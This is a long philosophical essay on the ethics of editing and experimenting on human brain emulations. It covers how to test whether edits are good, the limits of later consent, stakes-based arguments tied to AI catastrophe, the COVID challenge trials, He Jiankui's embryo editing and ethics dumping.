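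Restoration is also a flawed test. The brain may not return to how it was before the edit. Someone who has just lost a euphoric state may crave it, as many former heroin users do, so her wish to have it back shows little about whether it was good for her. And if the edit let the variant hold twelve ideas in mind at once, the restored variant might be unable to remember what that was like, much as people fail to reconstruct an argument they followed easily the night before.

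The staff are also not allowed to reverse an edit against the variant's wishes, so only variants that agree to a reversal would give this evidence. Suppose ten variants receive the same edit. Eight like it and refuse to give it up, while two dislike it and agree to the reversal. Both restored variants condemn the edit, so the staff hear unanimous disapproval of an edit that eight of the ten liked. Asking each copy before the edit to agree to a short reversal after a month would reduce the bias, but any variant could still refuse when the month was up.

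Outside judges can be less involved than either of these witnesses. They might interview the variant and its unedited twin over several weeks and report how each is doing, without knowing which is which, so that they don't see improvement just because they expect it.

It would be hard to hide the variant's identity from the judges for long, since a variant with an enlarged memory might reveal itself by repeating a list of thirty names. Suppose the judges recognise the variant half the time and, when they do, approve of 95% of good edits and 90% of bad ones, as the variants themselves do. Overall they would then approve of 87.5% of good edits and 55% of bad ones, and their approval would raise the probability that an edit was good only to about 28%, not 50%.

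Judges also see only behaviour, so they could fail to notice that a fluent variant was miserable. They might prefer the more agreeable copy, which would favour edits that made people docile. The laboratory would need to measure how often its judges are right on cases where the answer is already known. For instance, they could interview patients with mild frontal brain injuries alongside healthy people, but skill at spotting those injuries may not carry over to harms that no patient has had.

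The last test is whether the variant's approval survives reflection. Staff could wait until any initial excitement had worn off, tell the variant everything they knew about the edit's side effects, introduce it to its twin and ask someone to make the strongest case against the edit. Approval that lasted through this would be better evidence that the edit was good than a cheerful answer on the first day, because it would depend less on mood and misleading information.

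But the variant has to reflect with its edited mind, and if the edit changed its standards, careful thought will apply the changed standards more consistently. Also, the longer the staff wait for the excitement to fade, the more the variant will have built on the edit, and the more its approval will come from the attachment that Harman describes. For a memory edit, a few months might be a sensible compromise, with a second interview after a few years to catch harms that develop slowly.

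Blind judges and unedited copies are more useful together than separately because they make mistakes for different reasons. Suppose the judges' approval had raised the probability that an edit was good to 50%, and unedited copies approved of 70% of good edits and 30% of bad ones. The copies' approval would then raise the probability to 70%, provided that the two groups' errors were independent. A charming variant might fool both groups, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The staff should also decide in advance what to do when the groups disagree, or they will be tempted to trust whichever one liked the edit.

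### Whether later approval can give permission

Even perfect evidence that an edit was good would not show that the laboratory was entitled to make it. If a surgeon removes a patient's appendix without asking, and it turns out to have been about to burst, she may well be grateful. He has still operated without her permission and without knowing that she needed it. The staff in the example would be taking a four-in-five risk of a bad result. One variant's gratitude afterwards does not change those odds or excuse the harm to the variants for whom the same risk turned out badly.

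Harman thinks future gladness can be a good reason to believe that one should do something without being what makes it right. She notes that someone who equates well-being with satisfied desires would disagree, since on that theory the later satisfaction is part of what makes the choice good. But even that theory concerns how well someone's life goes, and a laboratory could improve a person's life and still wrong that person by editing them without asking.

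Paternalism seems to offer the laboratory a precedent. Parents make a child have injections she hates, and part of the usual defence is that she will agree with them when she grows up. The philosopher John Rawls accepted something like this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but thought later agreement was not enough. He imagined two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that could convert each to the other's view against their will. Both would sincerely accept their new beliefs, but imposing the process would still be wrong.

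An edit that produces its own approval is very close to the process Rawls describes. A child's later agreement to her injections carries weight because it comes from powers of reasoning that would have developed anyway, not from the injections. Paternalism is also excusable only when the person cannot decide for herself at the time. A healthy copy can decide, and the edits in the memory trials mainly benefit other people, so paternalism offers little justification for them.

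Emergency medicine offers another precedent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, doctors may enrol an unconscious patient in research without consent if she has no representative available, the research cannot wait, and a committee has approved this in advance. They must then obtain consent "to remain in the research" as soon as possible, from her if she recovers capacity or from a representative. This consent allows them to continue, but their reason for starting is that nobody could be asked.

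One such trial also suggests that people who are grateful after a treatment may not know whether it was the better choice. In a study of severely ill children in Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania, published in 2011, doctors could start treatment on a parent's spoken agreement and ask for written consent afterwards. Most parents whose children recovered would presumably have been thankful, whichever treatment the child had received. But about 10.5% of the children given rapid infusions of fluid died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who were not.

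A laboratory has time to ask a healthy copy for consent, so it cannot rely on the emergency rule. The rule would apply to a variant that an earlier edit had left in agony and unable to decide. Staff could relieve its distress at once and ask about further treatment when it recovered. As in a hospital, its later approval would permit them to continue and perhaps release them from any complaint it had.

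The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives later attitudes a larger role. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes that someone whose values will change should rate each possible life by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves value it. Suppose a copy rates life with an edit at 30 out of 100 and life without it at 60, but would rate the edited life at 90 after the edit. If it weights its present and later selves equally, the edited life scores 60, the same as the unedited one.

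An editor could break this tie by making the variant slightly more contented. If the variant then rated its life at 100, the average would rise to 65, although nothing else about that life had improved. The copy could protect itself by giving less weight to the ratings of later selves that have less in common with it. If the variant's rating had a weight of one quarter, the average would be only 47.5. This discount seems right when an edit changes somebody's values, but the result then depends heavily on a weight that nobody knows how to set.

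Shemmer accepts in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that future reasons sometimes have authority over a present choice, which is why a young worker should save for a pension she does not yet want. But the worker will grow old whatever she decides, whereas the variant's desires will exist only if somebody makes the edit, so they are a much weaker reason for making it. Besides, Pettigrew's method is for a person choosing her own future, and a laboratory that used it to choose for a copy would be taking the decision away from the copy.

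### Willingness built in from the start

If later approval cannot justify an edit, a developer might try to build in the approval from the start. A well-known test case is Sun Probe, a hypothetical AI designed to want to plunge into the Sun. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020) discusses it alongside Douglas Adams's talking cow, which urges diners to eat it.

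The case for allowing such beings comes mainly from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who defends creating artificial servants. If the servants enjoy their work, and their desires are strong and coherent enough to survive good reasoning, he sees nothing wrong with making them, because nobody suffers or acts against her own will. Some people like washing dishes for a living, and we admire a soldier who gives his life for his country.

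Schwitzgebel and Garza think that creating the cow is clearly wrong, because it values its own life less than somebody's dinner. Sun Probe is their hardest case. Its mission is worthwhile, its body is suited to that mission, and they are drawn to the idea that there is something beautiful in its existence. They think the problem is how it got its desires. They compare it with Second Probe, which is raised by robot parents, goes to school, and slowly decides to become a solar scientist. At launch the two probes might be identical except for their memories. But Second Probe had a long time to encounter other values and could have chosen another life, so its choice is more fully its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

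A defender of Sun Probe can reply that nobody chooses her upbringing, and that if two beings feel and reason alike, it is odd to call one's mission tragic and the other's noble. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, avoids this reply by arguing from self-respect instead of history. In his example, you see a train's passengers in a mirror without realising that one of them is you. It would be strange to decide, on recognising yourself, that this passenger alone deserves no respect. A being that fails to see its own worth is therefore making a mistake, however happy it is, and its makers are to blame. Schwitzgebel concedes that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and little suffering. He also cites Chomanski's objection that making servile beings displays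 the vice of manipulativeness, even if every servant approves.

A variant's willingness would come partly from values that the original formed over decades, as Second Probe did, and partly from edits, which might install a new value in an afternoon. An editor who made a variant eager to serve would be replacing values that a person had already reached for herself. In one respect this would be worse than creating Sun Probe, whose makers did not have to override anyone's existing values. If the eagerness were an accidental effect of a memory edit, the staff would not have manipulated anyone at first, but they would be taking advantage of it if they noticed and carried on.

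Bradley and Saad add that built-in willingness is a fragile justification. A being with Emma's abilities should be free to reflect on its values, and if it came to reject its treatment, the justification would no longer hold. A developer could preserve the justification only by preventing that reflection, which would be another wrong.

This matters most for edits meant to make emulations trustworthy, because a compliant variant and a trustworthy one would both tell the staff they were glad of the edit. One way to tell them apart is to ask the variant to agree to something a self-respecting person ought to refuse, such as a painful trial with no purpose. The staff would never run the trial and would explain afterwards, so the deception would be brief. If the variant agreed, its approval of the edit would be very weak evidence that the edit was good. A refusal would not prove that the edit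 was good, but it would show that the variant could say no to the staff.

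## Justifying harm by the stakes of averting an AI catastrophe

Supporters of an emulation-first strategy hope that human emulations could help to prevent other AI systems from killing everyone. If they are right, a laboratory could admit that its trials wrong some variants and still claim that stopping the trials would be worse.

### The sum

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme of edits would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points if it succeeded in time. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 8 million expected lives, meaning the number of lives at risk multiplied by the change in probability. But the programme might not succeed before other advanced AI arrives, so suppose it has a 1% chance of doing so. Better safety research on ordinary AI might also have done the same job, so suppose there is a 10% chance that nothing else would have. The expected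 benefit is then

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8,000 lives.

The laboratory described earlier started ten copies of each of 200 edits and caused distress in 1,900 variants. If no monitor paused them and each suffered for a full 30 subjective days, they would suffer for about 156 years in total. By comparison, 8,000 people with 40 years left to live would lose 320,000 years. The benefit is about 2,000 times the harm if a year of suffering is as bad as losing a year of life, and still about 200 times the harm if it is ten times as bad.

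Counting future generations makes the benefit far larger. Bostrom has estimated that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people would live. The same three guesses would then give ten billion expected lives. A forum post, *A crux against AI sentience work for long term future*, makes the related argument that the minds people mistreat in the near term will probably be a tiny fraction of all future digital minds. That may be true, but it does little to excuse the mistreatment, since a murder victim is also a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live.

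### How far the result depends on guesses

Nobody has data that would determine any of the three probabilities. The table shows how the result changes if each is ten times lower or higher.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of extinction if the programme succeeds | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Chance that it succeeds in time | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that nothing else would have done the work | 1% | 10% | 100% |
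| Expected lives saved | 8 | 8,000 | 8 million |

A laboratory that wanted to run the trials could choose the right-hand column, and a critic could not prove it wrong. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the programme makes things worse. A one-in-a-thousand chance that it raised the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cancel the whole benefit in the middle column.

Even if the 8,000 figure is right for the whole programme, only the lives that could not be saved without causing harm should be weighed against the suffering. If careful monitoring, proper consent and slow testing would reduce the chance of succeeding in time from 1% to 0.8%, the careless version would save an expected 1,600 more lives than the careful one. If careful testing also gave more reliable results, the careless version might save fewer lives than the careful one.

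Even at a 1% chance that Emma's interests match a human's, the last stage of her testing is equivalent to 100 million years of a human subject's life. If she suffered for only one year in a hundred, the expected suffering would be a million years, about three times the 320,000 years that the programme is expected to save. On these figures, someone who counts only people alive today should reject the project. But if future generations also count, the benefit is about 800 billion years, and the same reasoning supports the project.

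The larger sum would justify almost anything else too, because it leaves out who suffers, how, and whether they agreed. If cutting up the brains of living prisoners would produce the scans the programme needed, the 8,000 expected lives would justify killing several thousand prisoners. The ten billion would justify killing half the people now alive, provided the rest could carry on. A defender may reply that atrocities hardly ever help prevent extinction. That is surely true, but it makes the case against killing prisoners depend on an estimate of how useful their brains would be.

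### Whether rights give way

*Aggregative consequentialism* is the view that the right action is the one with the best total result, adding up harms and benefits to different people. The case for adding is quite strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one. If harms to different people could not be added, there would be no reason to save the five, and no reason not to switch a trolley from a track with one worker to a track with five.

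But people who would switch the trolley are usually horrified by a surgeon who kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. One explanation is that people have a right not to be used as a means without their consent. Switching the trolley does not use the worker on the side track, since the five would survive even if he were not there, but the surgeon needs the patient's body. An edited variant is in the patient's position, because the laboratory can learn nothing about an edit without someone to receive it.

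Some philosophers hold that such rights are absolute. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*). An absolute rule would be easy for a laboratory to follow and hard for it to evade by argument. But it would forbid harming one unwilling copy even if that were certain to save everybody else.

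Absolute rights also face the paradox of deontology. If violating rights is so bad, it seems odd to forbid one violation that would prevent many. The paradox could arise here because a catastrophe might hurt digital minds as well as people. According to *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, a forum post about an 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman argues that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. A laboratory might then say that it mistreats a few copies to prevent the mistreatment of billions. The usual answer is that each of us has a personal duty not to use other people, which we cannot fulfil by reducing how often people are used overall.

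Supporters of *threshold deontology* hold that rights outweigh good consequences until the stakes pass a certain level, above which the consequences decide. In the encyclopedia's example, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. In one version, the threshold is fixed. In another, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so a laboratory would need a much better reason to drive a variant into psychosis than to bore it for an afternoon.

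The main objection is that any threshold seems arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, its defenders must explain why 900 would not be enough. A threshold might also, oddly, make it permissible to endanger one more person when 999 are already in danger, because the rescuer could then torture an innocent person to save all 1,000. And if the threshold varies with the seriousness of the wrong, the view may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on harms the agent causes.

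The programme has about one chance in a million of saving everybody, and otherwise it saves nobody. Its expected benefit of 8,000 lives appears to cross the threshold in the example. But many people who would torture one person to stop a bomb that was certain to kill a thousand would not do it for one chance in a million of stopping a bomb that could kill 8 billion, although the second act has the larger expected benefit. If the threshold depended only on expected lives, anyone with a slightly credible plan for preventing extinction could cross it. A usable threshold therefore needs a minimum probability of success as well as a minimum number of lives. The minimum probability would also be arbitrary, but laws set arbitrary lines for voting and driving, and a line in roughly the right place is better than none.

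### The COVID-19 challenge trials

In 2020, researchers debated how much risk to volunteers the stakes of the pandemic could justify. That March, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed a human challenge trial, in which doctors would give young, healthy volunteers either a candidate COVID-19 vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose all of them to the virus. This might take months less than an ordinary trial, which has to wait until enough participants happen to catch the disease. With thousands of people dying every day, saving a few weeks could matter a great deal.

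Supporters of deliberately infecting volunteers with COVID-19 to test vaccines compared the danger with that of donating a kidney, which kills about three donors in 10,000. An early estimate of the risk of death for infected people in their twenties was about the same. Tens of thousands of people told the campaign group 1Day Sooner that they would take part. Critics, including the bioethicist Jeffrey Kahn and colleagues, replied that there was no reliable cure if a volunteer became seriously ill, that nobody knew the long-term effects, and that the trials were unlikely to make a vaccine available any sooner. In May 2020 the World Health Organization published eight criteria for such trials, including a strong scientific justification, independent review, and the selection of participants at the lowest risk.

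The critics turned out to be right about speed. In November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked, after an ordinary trial with more than 40,000 participants. The first challenge trial, led by Imperial College London, did not expose anyone to the virus until March 2021. Supporters can fairly answer that it might have started much earlier if governments had prepared for it in spring 2020. But the widespread infection that made a challenge trial seem urgent also sped up ordinary trials, which made a challenge trial less necessary.

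The London team put a small dose of the virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29, who had neither had the disease nor been vaccinated. They stayed in quarantine for at least two weeks and received about £4,500 each. Of the 34 whose results the team analysed, 18 became infected. Their virus levels peaked about five days after exposure, and rapid tests were a good guide to whether they were infectious. Nobody became seriously ill. Most of those infected lost some of their sense of smell, and a few had not fully recovered it after 90 days.

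A later study of the same volunteers, which William Trender and colleagues published in 2024, is a warning for anyone testing memory edits. Over the following year, the infected volunteers did slightly worse than the uninfected ones on cognitive tests, particularly of memory and planning, though none of them reported a lasting problem. The groups were small, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but the volunteers' own reports would not have revealed it.

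A team at Oxford tried to infect 36 people who had already had COVID-19, using up to 10,000 times the dose used in London. None developed a lasting infection, though five had brief ones. The results were useful for understanding immunity, but they also showed how quickly a challenge trial can lose its original purpose, because once most people were immune, the virus the researchers had prepared was of little use for comparing vaccines.

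### Testing the edits by the same standards

The vaccine debate centered on questions that reviewers ask about any high-risk study, including whether it is necessary, whether a less harmful method would work and whether it is likely to succeed. A laboratory testing memory edits would struggle to give satisfactory answers to any of them.

A safer or more capable emulation may not need a larger working memory. A laboratory could also get better work out of an unedited copy by giving it good software, more subjective time or colleagues. If those are enough, the trials are unnecessary, however important the strategy is. The stakes argument tends to obscure this because it counts the value of the whole strategy in favour of each trial.

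Gentler methods would also still be available. After the mouse trials in the worked example, about 11 of the 13 remaining edits would damage a person, so the laboratory has good reason to go back to partial models. An emergency could justify skipping a step only if the step took longer than the laboratory had. But then the programme would have little chance of succeeding in time, since finding two good edits in 13 trials would still leave it far from a trustworthy emulation.

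Challenge trials rely on a well-understood procedure. Doctors had been infecting volunteers with malaria, influenza and cholera for decades, and they knew that exposing people to a virus would infect some of them. Edits to emulated minds have no such record. A committee told that the programme has "one chance in a hundred" should ask what the figure is based on, and should not treat it as evidence if the only reason given is that it seems modest.

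Challenge trials limited the risks that volunteers could take. Doctors chose the smallest dose that would infect about half the volunteers, excluded people with known risk factors, and monitored the volunteers in hospital. An 85% chance of damage to the mind is nearly 3,000 times the estimated risk of death that supporters of the trials thought acceptable, although damage is not always as bad as death. A one in ten risk, which might persuade the laboratory to ask again, would still be over 300 times as high.

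The Nuremberg Code requires that an experiment's risk not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, but if the problem is extinction, this rule permits almost any risk. Protection for subjects then has to come from the Code's other rules, above all voluntary consent and the ban on experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable the subject. The Code's drafters had good reason not to rely only on weighing risk against importance, since the Nazi doctors had also claimed that their experiments would save lives.

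### Bradley and Saad on the lesser evil

Bradley and Saad consider how Emma's developer might defend mistreating her as a way to avoid a greater evil. The developer might say that treating her ethically would increase the danger of unsafe emulations taking power from humanity, that a worse developer would otherwise win, or that delaying the benefits of emulation to civilisation would be far worse than mistreating her. Bradley and Saad answer that history is full of atrocities in which people harmed outsiders for the sake of their own group, and that in other areas of life we set an extremely high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. They conclude that our first response to such a defence should be scepticism, though they do not say that the harm could never be justified.

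They also reject a plea of self-defence. Emma poses no immediate threat while she is in the laboratory, and destroying her for what she might do resembles assassinating innocent scientists because they have dangerous knowledge. If she is more dangerous than a scientist, that is because the developer created her. The plea is even weaker for the memory laboratory, which fears other AI systems rather than its own variants. Its position is closer to that of someone who injures a bystander while running from an attacker.

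A wartime case supports their scepticism. During the Second World War, the American armed forces used about 60,000 servicemen in research on defences against chemical weapons. Thousands of them entered gas chambers or contaminated fields to test protective clothing against mustard gas and similar agents. The danger was real, since armies had used mustard gas in the previous war, but nobody ended up using gas against American troops on the battlefield. The men were nominally volunteers, but an Institute of Medicine committee later found that recruiters had misled them, that many had suffered lasting illness, and that secrecy had kept them from getting proper care.

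The best reply to Bradley and Saad is that scepticism is only a starting point. Refusing to act has victims too, and if an AI system killed everyone, most of the dead would never have agreed to run that risk. Preventing extinction is also not a case of one group sacrificing another for its own benefit, because everyone is in danger, including digital minds if Shulman is right. Democracies have forced people to risk their lives when the danger was great enough. Britain conscripted soldiers against Nazi Germany, and few people now think it was wrong to do so.

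This reply shows that a lesser evil could be justified. But the comparison with conscription also shows how much a justification needs. The enemy was visible, the army had a reasonable chance of winning, a general law decided who had to serve, and the conscripts belonged to the country they were defending. Parliament could debate the policy and change it. A laboratory that selects copies in private, based on its own estimate of a danger that may never arrive, meets none of these conditions. The benefits are also less widely shared than they seem, because a variant that the staff delete after 30 days gains nothing if humanity survives.

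The expected-value calculation can include this scepticism. The 10% chance that nothing else would have averted the catastrophe is an estimate of how often people are right when they say that only a grave wrong can avert a disaster. If the historical record suggests that they are right one time in a thousand, the expected benefit falls from 8,000 lives to 80. So a consequentialist who knows that laboratories tend to overrate their own importance has reason to distrust the argument, even without believing in rights.

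### Volunteers and copies who never agreed

The stakes play a different role when the person at risk has consented. Using her then does not violate her right not to be used without consent. The remaining question is how much danger researchers may let her accept, and that depends partly on the stakes. People admire a firefighter who enters a burning building to save a child, but would think her foolish to take the same risk for a television.

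A copy could reasonably agree to a dangerous edit if it accepted the middle column of the table. If the programme needed a thousand equally useful trials like this one, each would save eight lives in expectation, and some people give a kidney to save one. In the low column, each trial would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation, which could hardly justify a serious risk to anyone. The copy should see both columns. If the staff tell it only that the survival of humanity is at stake, it may feel that it has no right to refuse. They should also say that the whole programme has about a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and that this figure too is a guess.

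Experimenting on a copy that never agreed is justified only if the stakes override the copy's right to refuse. But if the danger is as great and the trials as useful as the laboratory claims, it should be able to persuade some informed people to volunteer, and then it would not need unwilling copies. Supporters of challenge trials found tens of thousands of willing people within months. If nobody volunteers, even after independent advisers have explained the case, then the people best placed to weigh the risk do not find the case convincing, and the laboratory should ask why.

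This argument does not cover the damaged early emulations that can neither agree nor refuse, because no volunteer can take their place. A threshold deontologist could allow some of this harm if the catastrophe were likely, the work had a good chance of preventing it, and engineers had already learned all they could from animals and partial models. A one-in-a-million chance is far too small to meet this standard.

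## Developers who experiment without restraint

A developer that rejected all these limits could move its trials to a place where nobody enforces them. Medical researchers have done this often enough that the practice has a name, *ethics dumping*. The European Commission coined the term for a funding call in 2013. It comes from trade, where, as *Working Together to Make the World a Healthier Place* explains, a large company "dumps" goods at very low prices to drive out local competitors.

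### Documented cases

Researchers from rich countries have tried one ethics committee after another until they found the least demanding, and have refused to pay for serious injuries suffered during a trial. They have also moved experiments on monkeys and other primates that Europe prohibits to countries with weaker animal protection, according to Doris Schroeder in *Equitable research is not rocket science*. If Europe extended its rules on primates to software, a laboratory that wanted to test enhancements on emulated monkeys would have the same reason to move its experiments.

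*Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* (Liao, Ma and Lei, 2023) describes several cases in China. In 2008 a scientist from Tufts University in Massachusetts tested genetically modified rice on 72 primary school pupils without informed consent from them or their guardians. Greenpeace exposed the study four years later, and each child eventually received 80,000 yuan in compensation. In another case, the surgeon Sergio Canavero lost his university post in Turin after proposing to transplant a living person's head onto a donor's body. He found a partner in Harbin, but China's National Health Commission stopped the operation before it took place.

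### The edited embryos

The best-known case is He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who announced the first babies with edited genomes in November 2018. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, quote the official inquiry's finding that he had recruited eight couples since March 2017. In each couple the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and implanted edited embryos in two of the women. Three children were born.

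He Jiankui's edits did not produce the deletion he wanted in either of the twins born first, and there were unintended changes elsewhere in their genomes. The children did not need the edits, because washing the father's sperm before fertilisation effectively prevents HIV transmission. The team washed the sperm but did not tell the couples that there was a safe alternative to editing. The consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the payments and care offered to parents at 40,000 dollars.

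Oversight failed in several places. He Jiankui claimed a hospital's ethics committee had approved the study, but the hospital denied reviewing it and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so healthy people took the blood tests for them. A 2003 national guideline prohibited implanting edited embryos, but it had no legal force.

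Several foreign scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan. Liao and colleagues report that Michael Deem of Rice University, He's doctoral supervisor, was present when He explained the trial to couples. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello, an adviser to He's company, told He that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Any of them could have alerted the Chinese authorities, but apparently nobody did.

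In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences, one of them suspended, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. They were convicted of practising medicine without a licence, because the rules on embryos carried almost no penalties. Prosecutors could not use that charge against an engineer who abused emulations, because no court would regard software as a patient.

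China has since passed a Biosecurity Law and set up a national ethics committee. Chen and colleagues doubt that the culture behind the experiment has changed much. They note that the website of the *People's Daily*, an official newspaper, published an article celebrating the births as a historic breakthrough, then deleted it after the outcry. By January 2026 He Jiankui was editing genes again in Beijing, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times, though only in mice. He did not have his passport. That November, CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reported on a Chinese investigation into the girl's death the year before. She had received experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life.

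He Jiankui's embryo experiment fits the definition of ethics dumping poorly, although Liao and colleagues count it as an example. He was a Chinese scientist working in his own country, and he broke its rules instead of moving to escape them. The case is a warning that a determined researcher may need only forged papers and colleagues who keep quiet to run forbidden experiments on emulations.

### What the TRUST Code changed

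The main response to ethics dumping is TRUST (2018), a short code of conduct for international research based on fairness, respect, care and honesty. Schroeder led the drafting, which included people from communities that researchers had exploited. Under Article 14, researchers should not do in a poorer country what a rich one would prohibit or severely restrict. They may make exceptions for local conditions, such as a disease that rich countries do not have, if local partners agree and the researchers publish their reasons. Under another article, animal experiments should meet the higher of the two countries' standards.

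The European Commission adopted the code in 2018 and made it a condition of its research grants. Universities, publishers and other funders have since joined, most recently the Estonian Research Council in December 2025. But Schroeder still finds many examples of ethics dumping, and nobody seems to have measured whether the code has reduced it. A code that works through grants also does little to constrain people who don't need them. He Jiankui raised his own money, and a company developing emulations probably would too.

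### Why emulations make abuse easier

A laboratory that moves a trial abroad today has to find subjects there, but a developer of emulations could send its own. If a scan used ten bytes per synapse, and each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had 3,000 to 6,000 synapses, the scan would fill about 90 to 170 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The developer could move the drives in a small van or send the data over a network. The receiving country might not know that a trial was taking place.

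Abuse would also leave less evidence. The rice trial came to light because people could question the children and villagers, and He Jiankui's edits are still in three people. After a trial on emulations, staff could delete the variants and the logs. Chomanski replies that creating emulations would take many staff and large resources, which are hard to hide, and that investigators might find secret laboratories through their electricity use. This argument applies better to creating the first emulation than to running a stolen one, which needs far fewer people.

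Theft is the most troubling possibility. He Jiankui had to find eight couples and mislead them, but someone with a stolen scan would have as many subjects as they could afford to run, all of whom had refused or never been asked. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's concerns that people could bootleg digital minds and that it may be unclear who owns a brain scan. The fly games of September 2026 are a harmless example of what people do with open data. Even a laboratory with excellent consent procedures would endanger its volunteer by creating a scan worth stealing, and it should tell her about that risk before scanning her.

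### The race argument

Developers might admit that abuse is wrong and still argue that competition forces them into it. In Bradley and Saad's version, treating Emma ethically would take longer, a less ethical rival would capture the market first, and emulations would be worse off as a result. Some researchers in China have reasoned similarly. Liao and colleagues mention the phrase "overtaking on a curve", the idea that looser ethical restrictions let Chinese scientists get ahead of the West.

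Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning is self-fulfilling. If every developer acts on it, they create the race that each of them fears, and if none does, there is no such race to justify the abuse. Suppose that two laboratories both dislike abuse. Each rates the outcome 4 if both hold back, 3 if only the other holds back, 2 if neither does, and 1 if it holds back alone and loses to an abuser. If each thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint has an expected rating of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and abuse has an expected rating of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. Both laboratories could therefore mistreat their emulations merely because each expects the other to. They could avoid this by letting inspectors in, which would give each a reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

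The reply fails against a rival who would not hold back whatever others did. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, although the United States had given up such weapons three years earlier. Against a developer like that, *p* is close to zero, so restraint scores 1 and abuse scores 2. Bradley and Saad concede that their reply may not be decisive.

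Even if a rival would behave worse, abusing emulated minds to beat it has to improve the outcome enough to be worth it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harming 1,000 variants would raise a laboratory's chance of winning by five percentage points, and that a ruthless rival would harm 100,000 if it won. The abuse would prevent 5,000 expected harms and cause 1,000, so someone who adds up harms would accept it. If it raised the chance of winning by only half a point, it would prevent 500 and cause 1,000. The gain could easily be that small, because a rival can steal the results or speed up in response. The United States never restarted its own biological weapons programme and did not need one to deter the Soviet Union.

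Developers can also be wrong about the rival. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. By 1942 Germany had given up trying to build one during the war, and almost all of the physicists kept working after the Allies learned this in late 1944. A laboratory that justifies its experiments by pointing to a race should have to say who the rival is, how far behind the rival is, and what evidence would make the laboratory stop. Bradley and Saad add that the front runner has a special duty not to intensify the race. It is also best placed to show restraint, since it can give up some of its lead to run careful trials.

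### Remedies and their weak points

The most direct remedy is to control the scans. A laboratory could encrypt each one and divide the key between itself and a trustee, so that neither could start a copy alone. But somebody has to decrypt the emulation to run it, unless engineers can build the encrypted simulations or tamper-resistant machines that Sandberg has suggested. A leak is also permanent. If ten organisations held a scan and each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of it in any year, the chance of at least one leak in 20 years would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and having fewer holders would reduce it.

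Governments could instead license computing. If estimates of the computing required are right, only a large data centre could run a human emulation at normal speed, and the law could require its owner to ask customers what they were running. But an abuser could run the emulation at a hundredth of normal speed on about a hundredth of the processors, as long as they had enough memory to hold the whole brain. The emulation would not notice the slowdown, and the abuser's bill would look like an ordinary customer's. Cheaper computing would make licensing even less effective.

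Refusing to publish or buy the results would remove part of the motive for extreme experiments. Liao and colleagues think that pressure to publish and the hope of attracting investors drive some researchers to them. Nature Portfolio, which publishes the *Nature* journals, now encourages authors to disclose how they handled ethics and inclusion. But a company can do without journals. An edit is a list of changes to parameters, so a buyer could not tell from it how many variants had suffered to produce it. Buyers would need an independent record of every copy the seller had started.

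Joint rules between countries would leave developers fewer places to move to. A country could also apply its law to its citizens abroad, as many already do for child abuse. But a company could then move its headquarters and hire foreigners, so the joint rules would need the support of every country with enough computing power to run emulations, including those that don't worry about them.

Legal standing would let an emulation go to court, or let somebody go on its behalf. The Gizmodo article proposes rights for conscious emulations, including rights not to be experimented on and not to be shut down against their will. The right not to be experimented on would have to allow for consent, or it would forbid trials that an emulation wanted to join. Standing would help a variant whose laboratory obeyed court orders, but a copy in a secret data centre could not reach a lawyer and would depend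 on outsiders to find it.

### Competing protectors or a central authority

These remedies need somebody to enforce them, and Chomanski doubts that a single authority would do it well. In his view, if we cannot trust scientists with power over emulations, we cannot trust regulators either, since they are the same kind of people. Companies might gain control of an office that licensed the creation of emulations, as critics fear would happen if the state licensed parents. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from child protection investigations. Voters could correct a bad regulator, but he expects few of them to study how well it treats emulations.

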